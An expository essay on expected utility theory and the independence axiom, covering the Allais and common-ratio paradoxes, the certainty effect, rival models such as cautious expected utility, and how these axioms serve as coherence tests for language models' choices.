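# Expected utility theory and the independence axiom as a test of coherence in learned decision strategies

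## What expected utility theory requires of a decision-maker

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the result of a choice depends partly on chance. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how much the decision-maker wants that outcome. The expected utility of an option is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of this in 1738. The modern theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following that rule. Economists mostly use the theory to predict what people will do, while philosophers mostly use it to argue about what people ought to do. More recently, researchers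 have used it to test language models.

The options in the theory are lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They need not involve gambling. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* gives the example of a patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients. Having the operation is a lottery. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1. Certainties and gambles therefore fall under the same rules, which leads to the theory's most disputed consequences.

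L ≽ M means that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M, L ≻ M means that it ranks L strictly higher, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, while a tradition popular among economists takes it to be only a disposition to choose.

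The economists' reading is usually the workable one for a learned decision strategy, which is a rule for choosing that comes from training and that nobody wrote by hand. A reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, ends up with such a rule. So does a language model, whose habits of choice come from text and later rounds of feedback. Nobody wrote a utility function into the language model, and perhaps nothing inside it corresponds to one, so a tester has to work from a record of choices. It can still be unclear whose choices they are. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because it is not obvious that answers from different roles should agree.

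### Two questions about a chooser

Suppose a language model has reviewed a set of insurance claims and chosen which ones to forward. We can ask whether it chose correctly, and also whether its choices are consistent with one another. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) reports a study of this kind with two language models and treats these as separate assessments that can give different results. An agent with unusual beliefs or tastes can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with an expert, while another agent can match the expert on one claim but choose inconsistently elsewhere.

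Checking for correctness requires an external answer key. Helzner could not produce a credible one for the claims, because that would have meant asking experts what they would choose, and experts' choices vary. Using actual outcomes as the key would be worse, because a good decision that turned out badly through luck would be marked wrong.

Expected utility theory addresses only whether choices fit together as a stated standard requires. Choices that do are coherent, whatever one thinks of the aims behind them. Some failures are recognizable without an answer key. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), for example, small language models often chose an action that contradicted the belief they had reported in the same response. But Andrews points out that a model could satisfy every axiom of the theory and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

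### The four axioms

The axioms also use the mixture pL + (1−p)N, which is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise.

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both). Offered a sure 3000 or an 80% chance of 4000, the agent prefers one of them or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. An agent that ranks the train above the bus and the bus above the car ranks the train above the car.
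- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some p from 0 to 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ~ M. Some chance of 4000, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good to the agent as a sure 3000.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

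*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) takes these same four conditions as its tests of rationality in language models.

Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Completeness is easy to accept for a choice between two investment portfolios, but a person might reasonably have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. If preference just means choice, though, completeness is nearly automatic, because the agent has to pick something. A language model that must answer A or B will therefore satisfy this axiom, but that shows little about the model.

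Transitivity has the strongest support, partly because an agent that violates it is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it poorer with nothing in return. Some people think continuity is too strong because they doubt that any chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small chance of death.

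Stefánsson adds a condition that other lists leave implicit, the reduction of compound lotteries. Only the final probabilities matter, not the number of stages it takes to reach them. Winning £5,000 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row is the same lottery as winning £5,000 by drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. The condition rules out any liking or dislike for gambling as such, although it seems harmless.

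Independence is the axiom that critics attack most. The two coin flips between drinks illustrate the reasoning behind it. If the coin lands on water, the agent gets water whichever flip it chose, so this outcome gives it no reason to favour either flip. If the coin lands the other way, the agent gets tea from one flip and coffee from the other, and it prefers tea. It therefore has no reason to choose the flip with coffee. Critics usually reply that outcomes which never occur together can still affect each other's value. For example, getting nothing may be worse for someone who could have had a fortune for certain. The best-known case of this is the set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

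The words "if and only if" in the axiom matter, but many presentations, including Stefánsson's, give only one direction: if L is at least as good as M, then the mixture with L is at least as good as the mixture with M. This weaker condition allows an agent that wants a prize but cares only whether it has some chance of winning, so that it is indifferent between a 1% chance and a certain win. No utility function fits this agent, because the prize would need a higher utility than nothing, and a certain win would then have to beat a 1% chance. The full axiom excludes the agent because it requires a strict preference to stay strict after mixing. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, argues more generally that versions of independence differ significantly in how much they support the theory.

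### From axioms to utilities and back

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

and pᵢ is the probability that L gives to outcome xᵢ. Theorists call this a representation theorem, because the function u represents the preferences in numbers.

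It is easy to show that an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility must satisfy independence. The expected utility of a mixture of L and N is p·EU(L) + (1−p)·EU(N). Replacing L with M leaves the N term unchanged, so the comparison between the two mixtures depends only on EU(L) and EU(M). Anyone who finds a genuine violation of independence has therefore ruled out every possible utility function without having to guess what the agent wants.

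Surprisingly, the converse also holds: if an agent satisfies the axioms, there is a utility function whose expectation it maximises, even if the agent has no concept of utility. Andrews bases a proposal for evaluating AI systems on this equivalence. A tester can check the axioms using a model's own answers, without human labels, and if the model passes, some well-defined objective would explain its choices.

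Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences over infinitely many lotteries. A real test uses a finite list, and a condition like continuity places no restriction on preferences over a finite list, so Andrews relies on later theorems made for finite data. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem also justifies only describing the agent *as if* it maximised u, and is not evidence that the agent does any such calculation internally.

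The function u can be multiplied by any positive number and shifted by any constant and still represent the same preferences, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam is instead set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok's utility is 4. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1. There is therefore no common unit for comparing a utility of 10 for one agent with a utility of 10 for another, whether the agents are people or language models.

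A ranking of outcomes is too little information to settle a choice under risk. The choice also depends on how the gaps in utility between outcomes compare, which rescaling cannot change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice.

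### Why independence makes preferences linear

The independence axiom requires a decision-maker to ignore what two options share when choosing between them. An example with three sums of money (nothing, 3000 and 4000) shows in four steps that this requirement is much stronger than it sounds.

1. By continuity, there is some chance of 4000, with nothing otherwise, that the agent ranks equal to a sure 3000. Say that chance is 5/6.
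2. Now take a lottery with a 50% chance of 3000, a 20% chance of 4000 and a 30% chance of nothing. By independence, the agent does not mind if a 5/6 chance of 4000 takes the place of the 3000. The rest of the lottery is a shared part, and the swap exchanges two things the agent ranks equal.
3. The lottery now contains only 4000 and nothing. The total chance of 4000 is 0.2 + 0.5 × 5/6, or about 0.617.
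4. Every other lottery over these sums boils down to a single chance of 4000 in the same way, and the larger chance wins. (Independence again: once the shared part drops out, what remains is an extra slice of 4000 against an equal slice of nothing.)

So the agent ranks every lottery by one number, the chance of winning 4000 plus 5/6 of the chance of winning 3000. Its preferences are linear in probabilities, meaning that each probability is multiplied by a constant and the results are added. No probability is squared or multiplied by another, and none gets a bonus for reaching 1. Moving one percentage point of probability from winning nothing to winning 3000 is therefore worth the same to the agent whether it raises the chance of 3000 from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%.

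The constants 0, 5/6 and 1 are the agent's utilities. The theorem permits multiplying them by 1.2, which gives u(0) = 0, u(3000) = 1 and u(4000) = 1.2. An agent with these utilities values four lotteries as follows.

| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Chance of 3000 | Chance of 4000 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 3000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% chance of 4000 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 25% chance of 3000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
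| 20% chance of 4000 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

It prefers the sure 3000 to the 80% chance of 4000, and the 25% chance of 3000 to the 20% chance of 4000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) shows the pattern in a diagram called the probability triangle, or Marschak–Machina triangle. Each point in the triangle is a lottery over three outcomes. The horizontal axis gives the probability of the worst outcome, the vertical axis gives the probability of the best, and the remainder is the probability of the middle one. Here, a sure 3000 is at the bottom left corner, a sure 4000 is at the top, and a sure 0 is at the bottom right. Moving up or to the left always gives a better lottery.

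An indifference curve connects lotteries that the agent ranks equally. Under expected utility theory these curves are straight, parallel lines, and both properties follow from independence. They are straight because any mixture of two equally good lotteries is just as good as either, and the mixtures of two points fill the line between them. They are parallel because mixing both ends of such a line with another lottery, in the same proportion, gives the ends of a shorter line parallel to the first, and by independence these new ends are also equally good.

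The slope of the lines is (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂), where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes. For the agent in the table, the slope is 1/0.2 = 5, so for each extra percentage point of risk of ending up with nothing, the agent needs five extra points of chance at 4000. Swapping the 25% chance of 3000 for the 20% chance of 4000 adds five points of risk, so the agent would need 25 points of chance at 4000. It gets only 20, so it declines.

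The line from the sure 3000 to the 80% chance of 4000 has slope 4, and so does the line from the 25% chance of 3000 to the 20% chance of 4000. Since the agent's indifference lines have the same slope everywhere, it must choose the same way in both problems. If that slope is above 4, it prefers the 3000 option in both. If the slope is below 4, it prefers the 4000 option in both, and at exactly 4 it is indifferent in both. No choice of utilities lets it strictly prefer the sure 3000 in the first problem and the 20% chance of 4000 in the second.

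### Risk aversion is not incoherence

An 80% chance of 4000 is worth 3200 on average. The agent in the table turns this down for a sure 3000, giving up 200 in expected money, so it is risk averse. An agent that cared only about average winnings would have indifference lines of slope 3 and would take the chance of 4000 at both 80% and 20%. The two agents have different preferences, but both are coherent under expected utility theory.

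Bernoulli observed that a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing might be a sensible purchase at 9,000 ducats for a rich man but a foolish one for a pauper, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The modern theory represents this with a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows. As Stefánsson explains, someone with such a function refuses an even bet to win or lose £5,000, while someone whose function gets steeper accepts it. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used a function that flattens over some ranges of wealth and steepens over others to try to explain why some people both insure their houses and go to casinos.

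If we score a learned strategy by how often it picks the option with the higher average payoff, we treat risk neutrality as the correct attitude to risk. A cautious model will score badly on this test, even though its choices may be entirely coherent.

Expected utility theory limits the forms that caution about risk can take. Matthew Rabin showed that caution over small sums commits an expected utility maximiser to extreme caution over large ones. Suppose an agent would turn down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, however rich it was. To be consistent, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount. An agent with these preferences would still be coherent, but hardly anyone would want to admit to having them. No utility function over sums of money can express an extra premium for certainty itself, because under the theory a lottery with expected utility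 x and a sure outcome with utility x are equally good.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

All of this assumes that the decision-maker is given the probabilities, as in roulette, but in most decisions they aren't given. Someone betting on a football match, for example, isn't told the probability that the star striker will be injured. Economists call such cases decisions under uncertainty, and use "risk" for cases with known probabilities.

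In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage extended the theory to uncertainty, where no probabilities are given. His agent chooses between acts, each of which specifies the outcome in every possible state of the world. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences over acts satisfy six axioms can be described as maximising expected utility with probabilities of its own. The preferences determine those probabilities uniquely, and they determine the utilities up to the usual scale factor and constant. This version is called subjective expected utility theory.

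An agent's beliefs can be inferred from its preferences between bets. If someone prefers a bet that pays a prize when a coin lands heads to one that pays the same prize when it lands tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. Savage's axioms guarantee that all such comparisons fit a single probability function. It follows that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same outcomes with the same subjective probabilities. Acts can therefore be treated as lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem completes the proof.

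The sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence in Savage's system. Savage introduced it with a story about a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage left the principle informal and used it to motivate two of his axioms. Nearly everyone since has applied the name to just one of them, P2, which concerns four acts and an event E.

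| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Suppose act f yields X if E happens and Z otherwise, while g yields Y if E happens and Z otherwise. Let f′ and g′ be the same acts with W in place of Z. Savage's axiom requires that the agent prefer f to g if and only if it prefers f′ to g′. This corresponds to independence: if p is the agent's probability for E, then f is a mixture of X with weight p and Z with weight 1−p, g is the same mixture with Y in place of X, and Z is the shared third lottery. Savage's axiom is also the main reason the agent's probabilities add up properly, which independence does not have to ensure.

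The sure-thing principle applies only if the act does not affect how likely the event is. Pearl's *The Sure-Thing Principle* discusses a variant of the businessman example in which the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would help a candidate who would be a disaster for the city. He might then prefer to own the property whoever wins and still have good reason not to buy it. This problem does not arise with lotteries, where each option carries its own probabilities.

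### A different axiom with a similar name

People often confuse the independence axiom with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is about adding or removing options from a menu. If an agent picks apple pie over blueberry, adding cherry pie to the menu should not make it switch to blueberry. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes this condition among the axioms it formulates for language models, so both kinds of independence now appear in the same literature.

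The two conditions differ in where the third thing appears. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom, it is part of both options, so the agent may end up with it whichever it chooses. In the menu condition, it is a separate option that the agent gets only by choosing it. An agent can satisfy either condition and violate the other. The pie-eater violates the menu condition in a choice that involves no lotteries. Conversely, an agent that has one fixed ranking of all lotteries and always takes the highest-ranked option on offer satisfies the menu condition, because adding options it does not want never changes its choice. But it violates the independence axiom if it ranks a sure 3000 above an 80% chance of 4000, and a 20% chance of 4000 above a 25% chance of 3000.

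## Why a sure outcome is used to test independence

The standard test of the independence axiom consists of two choices between lotteries, one of which includes a sure outcome. Maurice Allais published the original in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953), with prizes of 100 million and 500 million French francs. Later authors usually make the prizes 1 million and 5 million dollars:

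- Problem 1: option A is 1 million for sure. Option B is a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Problem 2: option C is an 11% chance of 1 million, and otherwise nothing. Option D is a 10% chance of 5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D, but nobody who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer both. Preferring A to B means that

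u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0),

and taking 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m).

This is the previous inequality reversed, so the two can't both be true.

It is easier to see what went wrong if we imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

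| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

On the first eleven tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. The last 89 tickets pay the same whichever option the person picks, 1 million in Problem 1 and nothing in Problem 2. The problems differ only in this shared prize, which makes them a common-consequence pair. The independence axiom requires the person to ignore that difference when choosing.

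Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that this argument also relies on the principle that only final probabilities matter. To apply the axiom, we must treat a sure million as an 11% chance of a million combined with an 89% chance of a million. The two are mathematically identical, but someone who likes certainty may not see a guaranteed million as a combination of chances.

### The common-ratio pair

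The lotteries over 3000 and 4000 that illustrated the axioms come from a 1979 experiment with 95 subjects by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) uses this experiment as its main example.

| Problem | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| With a sure outcome | 3000 for sure | 80% |
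| With a sure outcome | 80% chance of 4000 | 20% |
| Both options risky | 25% chance of 3000 | 35% |
| Both options risky | 20% chance of 4000 | 65% |

More than half of the subjects chose both a sure 3000 over an 80% chance of 4000 and a 20% chance of 4000 over a 25% chance of 3000. With u(0) = 0, expected utility theory implies u(3000) > 0.8u(4000) for the first choice and 0.20u(4000) > 0.25u(3000) for the second. Multiplying the second inequality by 4 gives 0.8u(4000) > u(3000), which contradicts the first.

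The risky problem divides both winning probabilities by four, from 100% to 25% and from 80% to 20%, so the two problems form a common-ratio pair. In terms of the axiom, each risky option is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the other problem, and otherwise nothing. In Allais's more extreme version, people choose between 100 million for sure and a 98% chance of 500 million, and then between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million.

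As with any violation of independence, no utility function fits either pair of choices. This helps a lot when testing a language model, because nobody can be sure that it values money at all. The only exception is an agent that is exactly indifferent between the options, since it may pick either.

Consistent answers are much weaker evidence than inconsistent ones. An agent that always picks the larger prize will pass the test, and an agent that favors certainty may also pass if the gamble is so good or so bad that this preference never changes its choice.

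Kahneman and Tversky found that people favour an option more when its outcome is sure than expected utility theory allows, and they called this the certainty effect. The opposite pattern, taking the 80% chance of 4000 and then the 25% chance of 3000, violates independence just as much.

### What Allais argued

Allais thought that a very prudent person could choose A and D and be entirely reasonable, in which case the axiom is a bad standard of rationality. He did not present his problems as evidence that people are irrational. Mongin shows, from the records of a 1952 Paris conference where Allais debated Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson, that the dispute was mainly about how a rational person should choose.

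Allais (1988), in *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, his Nobel lecture, said the paradox existed "in appearance only" and attributed the choices to a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty". His underlying objection was that, in expected utility theory, a gamble's value depends only on the average of the psychological values it might deliver, not on how widely they spread around that average. A defender of the theory can reply that the utility function already reflects the agent's attitude to risk, because it comes from the agent's choices between gambles. Allais rejected this because he believed one could measure psychological value without asking about any risky choice. If he was right, a reasonable person might also care about the spread of those values.

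He also ran a survey in 1952 with about a hundred people who had good training in probability. When he analysed the results in the 1970s, he concluded that no utility function could explain the choices of any of them. Their training makes simple confusion about percentages an unlikely explanation, but the survey doesn't show that they would have defended their choices after seeing the algebra. Savage himself chose A and D and then decided that his preferences were subtly mistaken, as Andreoni and Sprenger (2009) recount in *Certain and Uncertain Utility*.

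Andreoni and Sprenger think that later economists neglected half of Allais's idea, his claim that people who are "far from certainty" behave consistently with expected utility theory. If he was right, a test that compares two problems with only risky options will usually find no violations of independence, so the tester has to compare a problem that includes a sure outcome with one that doesn't.

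### How much certainty matters

To check this, Andreoni and Sprenger gave 134 students one of three hypothetical choices.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million for sure | 99% chance of 50 million | 22 of 52 (42%) |
| 99% chance of 10 million | 98% chance of 50 million | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| 98% chance of 10 million | 97% chance of 50 million | 13 of 42 (31%) |

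Each row multiplies the probabilities in the row above by about 0.99, with slight rounding in favour of the safer option. Under expected utility theory, the share choosing that option should therefore never fall from one row to the next. It fell by about 20 percentage points once the sure outcome was gone, and the later rise could be due to chance. The drop is suggestive but not strong evidence, because the groups were small, each student saw only one problem, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

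Larger studies also found fewer violations when no outcome was certain, though rarely none. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, about 50% of people violated expected utility theory in Allais's original problems, but only about 32% did when every option had some chance of every prize. Kahneman and Tversky had also found violations without any sure outcome. Most of their subjects preferred a 90% chance of 3000 to a 45% chance of 6000, but when the chances were tiny, most preferred the 6000, even though it was still half as likely as the 3000.

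### Three models of the certainty effect

Economists have proposed several models that allow certainty a special role. The three below differ in what they predict away from certainty, and in whether they predict that people will ever choose a dominated option. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching some sum. For example, a lottery with a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30 dominates a sure $10, since it can't pay less and might pay more.

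The u–v model, the simplest approach, gives the agent two utility functions, v for sure outcomes and u for outcomes of a gamble, with v(x) greater than u(x) for any positive sum x. Suppose that u(x) = x and v(x) = 1.1x, so that certainty adds a 10% premium. The sure 3000 is then worth 3300 and the 80% chance of 4000 is worth 3200, so the agent takes the 3000. When neither option is certain, the 25% chance of 3000 is worth 750 and the 20% chance of 4000 is worth 800, so the agent switches to the chance of 4000.

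Among gambles with no certain outcome, this agent satisfies expected utility theory exactly, because it evaluates them all with the same function u. Its violations all come from the jump in value at probability 1. The jump also makes the agent violate continuity, because no chance of 4000 is exactly as good as a sure 3900. The sure 3900 is worth 4290, while a 99.9% chance of 4000 is worth only 3996 and a sure 4000 is worth 4400.

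The agent will also choose some dominated options. It values a gamble with a 95% chance of 3000 and a 5% chance of 4000 at 3050, but values a sure 3000 at 3300. Any premium for certainty has this effect, because a small enough chance of a better prize can't make up for losing the premium. Andreoni and Sprenger accept this as a prediction that experiments can check, while other economists consider it a serious flaw.

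The model also shows why testers have to choose their numbers carefully. With a 10% premium, the agent switches only if the gamble in the first problem offers a 75% to 82.5% chance of 4000. At 70% it would take the 3000 option in both problems, and at 90% it would take the 4000 option in both.

**Disappointment aversion.** Here people judge an outcome partly by comparing it with what they expected, and a disappointment counts for more than an equally large pleasant surprise. A sure outcome can't disappoint. In the version that Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, set out, a lottery with a chance r of a better prize Y, and otherwise a worse prize X, has the value

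r·u(Y) + (1−r)·u(X) − (λ−1)·r(1−r)·[u(Y) − u(X)].

The first two terms are the expected utility. The last term is a penalty for possible disappointment, where λ is the weight of a disappointment relative to an equal pleasant surprise. The penalty is zero when r is 0 or 1.

With u(x) = x and λ = 1.5, the 80% chance of 4000 is worth 3200 minus a penalty of 320, or 2880, so the agent prefers the sure 3000. The 25% chance of 3000 is worth about 469 and the 20% chance of 4000 is worth 480, so of these two the agent prefers the chance of 4000.

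This model has no jump. Raising the chance of the better prize by one percentage point is worth λ times its usual value when r is close to 1, its usual value when r is one half, and 2−λ times its usual value when r is close to 0. The agent therefore departs from expected utility theory at all probabilities, although the departures can be small.

If λ is greater than 2, the last of those multipliers is negative, so adding a small chance of a better prize lowers a lottery's value. An agent with λ = 3 values a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30 at $9.10, so it prefers a sure $10. David Bell's 1985 model and the more recent one by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin allow such choices. Faruk Gul's 1991 model and one by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden include assumptions that rule them out.

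Cautious expected utility, developed by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, starts from a weaker axiom called negative certainty independence. If a lottery L is at least as good as a sure outcome x, and both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion, the axiom requires the mixture with L to be at least as good as the mixture with x. The intuition is that a gamble preferred to a sure outcome should still be preferred once that outcome is no longer certain. However, the axiom places no such restriction on someone who initially prefers the sure outcome. It therefore allows a person to choose a sure 3000 over an 80% chance of 4000 and then a 20% chance of 4000 over a 25% chance of 3000, but not to make the opposite choice in both cases.

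The authors prove that an agent satisfies this axiom, along with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money over less, exactly when it behaves as if it were unsure which of several utility functions to use. For each function, it works out the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum that would be just as good. It then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums:

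V(L) = the lowest value of c(L, v) over all functions v in the set,

where c(L, v) is the certainty equivalent of L under v. (If there is no lowest value, V(L) is the limit that the values approach from above.) Someone who thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500, for example, would pay at most $3,500. This caution never reduces the value of a sure sum, because a sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every function.

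Their worked example uses two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. The table gives the certainty equivalents for the common-ratio pair.

| Lottery | Exponential function | Power function | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 3000 | 3000 | 3000 | 3000 |
| 80% chance of 4000 | 2904 | 3026 | 2904 |
| 25% chance of 3000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

An agent with only the exponential function would choose the 3000 option both times, and one with only the power function would choose the 4000 option both times. The agent with both functions violates independence because the exponential function gives the lower certainty equivalent for the 80% gamble, while the power function gives the lower one for the two long shots. For prizes below 1000, the power function always gives the lower certainty equivalent, so the agent with both would satisfy expected utility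 theory if the stakes were small. Several experiments have found fewer Allais-type violations with small prizes.

In the probability triangle, the indifference curve through the sure middle prize is the steepest, so aversion to risk is greatest there. Violations of independence can also occur when both options are gambles. But if someone prefers the 3000 option in one risky problem and switches to the 4000 option when the chances shrink further, the model implies that they would also prefer the 3000 option if it were certain.

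An agent that follows cautious expected utility never prefers a dominated option. Every utility function in its set increases with money, so the dominating lottery has the higher certainty equivalent under each function, and its lowest certainty equivalent can't be below that of the dominated lottery. The u–v model, by contrast, violates both dominance and negative certainty independence. Gul's version of disappointment aversion is a special case of cautious expected utility.

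Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show that the same behaviour could come from an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Such an agent might satisfy independence wherever it can compare two lotteries, and choose the sure outcome whenever it can't compare that outcome with a gamble. A tester who sees only the agent's choices couldn't tell whether it was violating independence or choosing the sure outcome because it couldn't compare the options.

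### Testing independence away from certainty

A common way to measure attitudes to risk is to ask people what sure sum they value as much as a given gamble. Every such question includes a sure outcome, so the answers can't show how people treat probabilities when nothing is sure. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore make both options risky, using what they call an uncertainty equivalent.

They offered a gamble with a probability p of a smaller prize X and otherwise a larger prize Y, such as a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $30. They then looked for the probability q at which a q chance of Y, with nothing otherwise, was just as good. With u(0) = 0, expected utility theory requires

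q = 1 − p·[1 − u(X)/u(Y)].

If a gamble pays X with probability p and a fixed outcome otherwise, its expected utility plotted against p is a straight line. This holds for any utility function, because preferences that satisfy independence are linear in probabilities. When p reaches 1, the gamble becomes a sure X.

The rival theories predict different shapes. Disappointment aversion gives a curve that flattens as p rises and may turn upwards near p = 1. The u–v model gives a straight line with an upward jump at p = 1. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's own alternative, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, which makes the curve fall more steeply near p = 1.

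The subjects were 76 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. Each faced eight values of p, from 5% to 100%, for each of three pairs of prizes: $10 and $30, $30 and $50, and $10 and $50. In each of these 24 tasks, they worked down a list on which the chance of the larger prize rose from 5% to 99%, and the row where they switched options gave an estimate of q. The experimenters paid out one choice at random, and average earnings were $24.50.

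A straight line fitted the results well up to p = 75%. For the prizes of $10 and $50, the fit held all the way to certainty. For the other two pairs, q rose above the line from about p = 90%. In the $10 and $30 tasks, average q was about 53.8% when p was 95% and 54.1% when p was 100%, although on the line it would have fallen by more than two points. On average, then, subjects valued a sure $10 slightly more than a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30, even though the sure $10 is the dominated option.

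Of the 76 subjects, 29 (38%) gave answers of this kind at least once in comparisons between p = 95% and p = 100%. The paper's claim that expected utility theory fails near certainty for about 40% of people is based on this figure. The rate of such violations was 17.5% in these comparisons and 4.3% in comparisons that didn't involve certainty. The results for the other 47 subjects followed a straight line throughout, partly because everyone whose answers turned upwards at the end had already been removed.

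There are two reasons for caution. Although the fit away from certainty was good, a statistical test rejected an exactly straight line even for p up to 75%, which favours disappointment aversion over the u–v model. The dominance violations were also inferred, since nobody directly chose a sure $10 over the better gamble. The rows were mostly five points apart, so switching one row late could produce a violation, and random error probably explains some of them.

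The evidence against prospect theory is stronger, because q did not fall more steeply near certainty. But when the same students stated the sure sums they considered equivalent to gambles, their answers showed the usual pattern of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. This pattern was stronger among students who had violated dominance near certainty more often. Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that some of what economists have interpreted as distorted probabilities may be a preference for certainty. If the dominance violations reflect real preferences, cautious expected utility can't explain the whole result either.

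### People who prefer the gamble

In most common-ratio experiments, including Kahneman and Tversky's, the experimenters pick a gamble that most people will turn down in favor of the sure outcome. If 80% of people choose the sure outcome, only the other 20% can show the reverse pattern, so the design makes the certainty effect look like the main source of violations.

*A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty* (Jain and Nielsen, 2024) used 45 gambles spread evenly over the probability triangle for prizes of $10, $20 and $30. Students chose between a gamble and a sure $20, and then between mixtures of each with a sure $10. Some gambles were attractive and others were poor, so students often preferred the gamble in the first choice. In the main version, with 118 students, those who first chose the sure $20 violated independence 15% of the time, while those who first chose the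 gamble violated it 39% of the time, by switching to the safer option once it was no longer certain. Negative certainty independence rules out this second pattern, which is called the reverse certainty effect.

Certainty itself made little difference. When the sure $20 was replaced with a 90% chance of $20 and a 5% chance each of $10 and $30, the overall rate of violations fell only from 25% to 22%, and the reverse pattern remained much more common. Random errors are more likely in close decisions, but the difference persisted after adjusting for how evenly each problem divided the students.

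The prizes were small, which may have weakened any preference for certainty. Each student was also paid for only one of 68 choices, so even the "sure" $20 was not certain when they chose it. But Andreoni and Sprenger also paid for only one randomly selected choice, and their prizes were not much larger.

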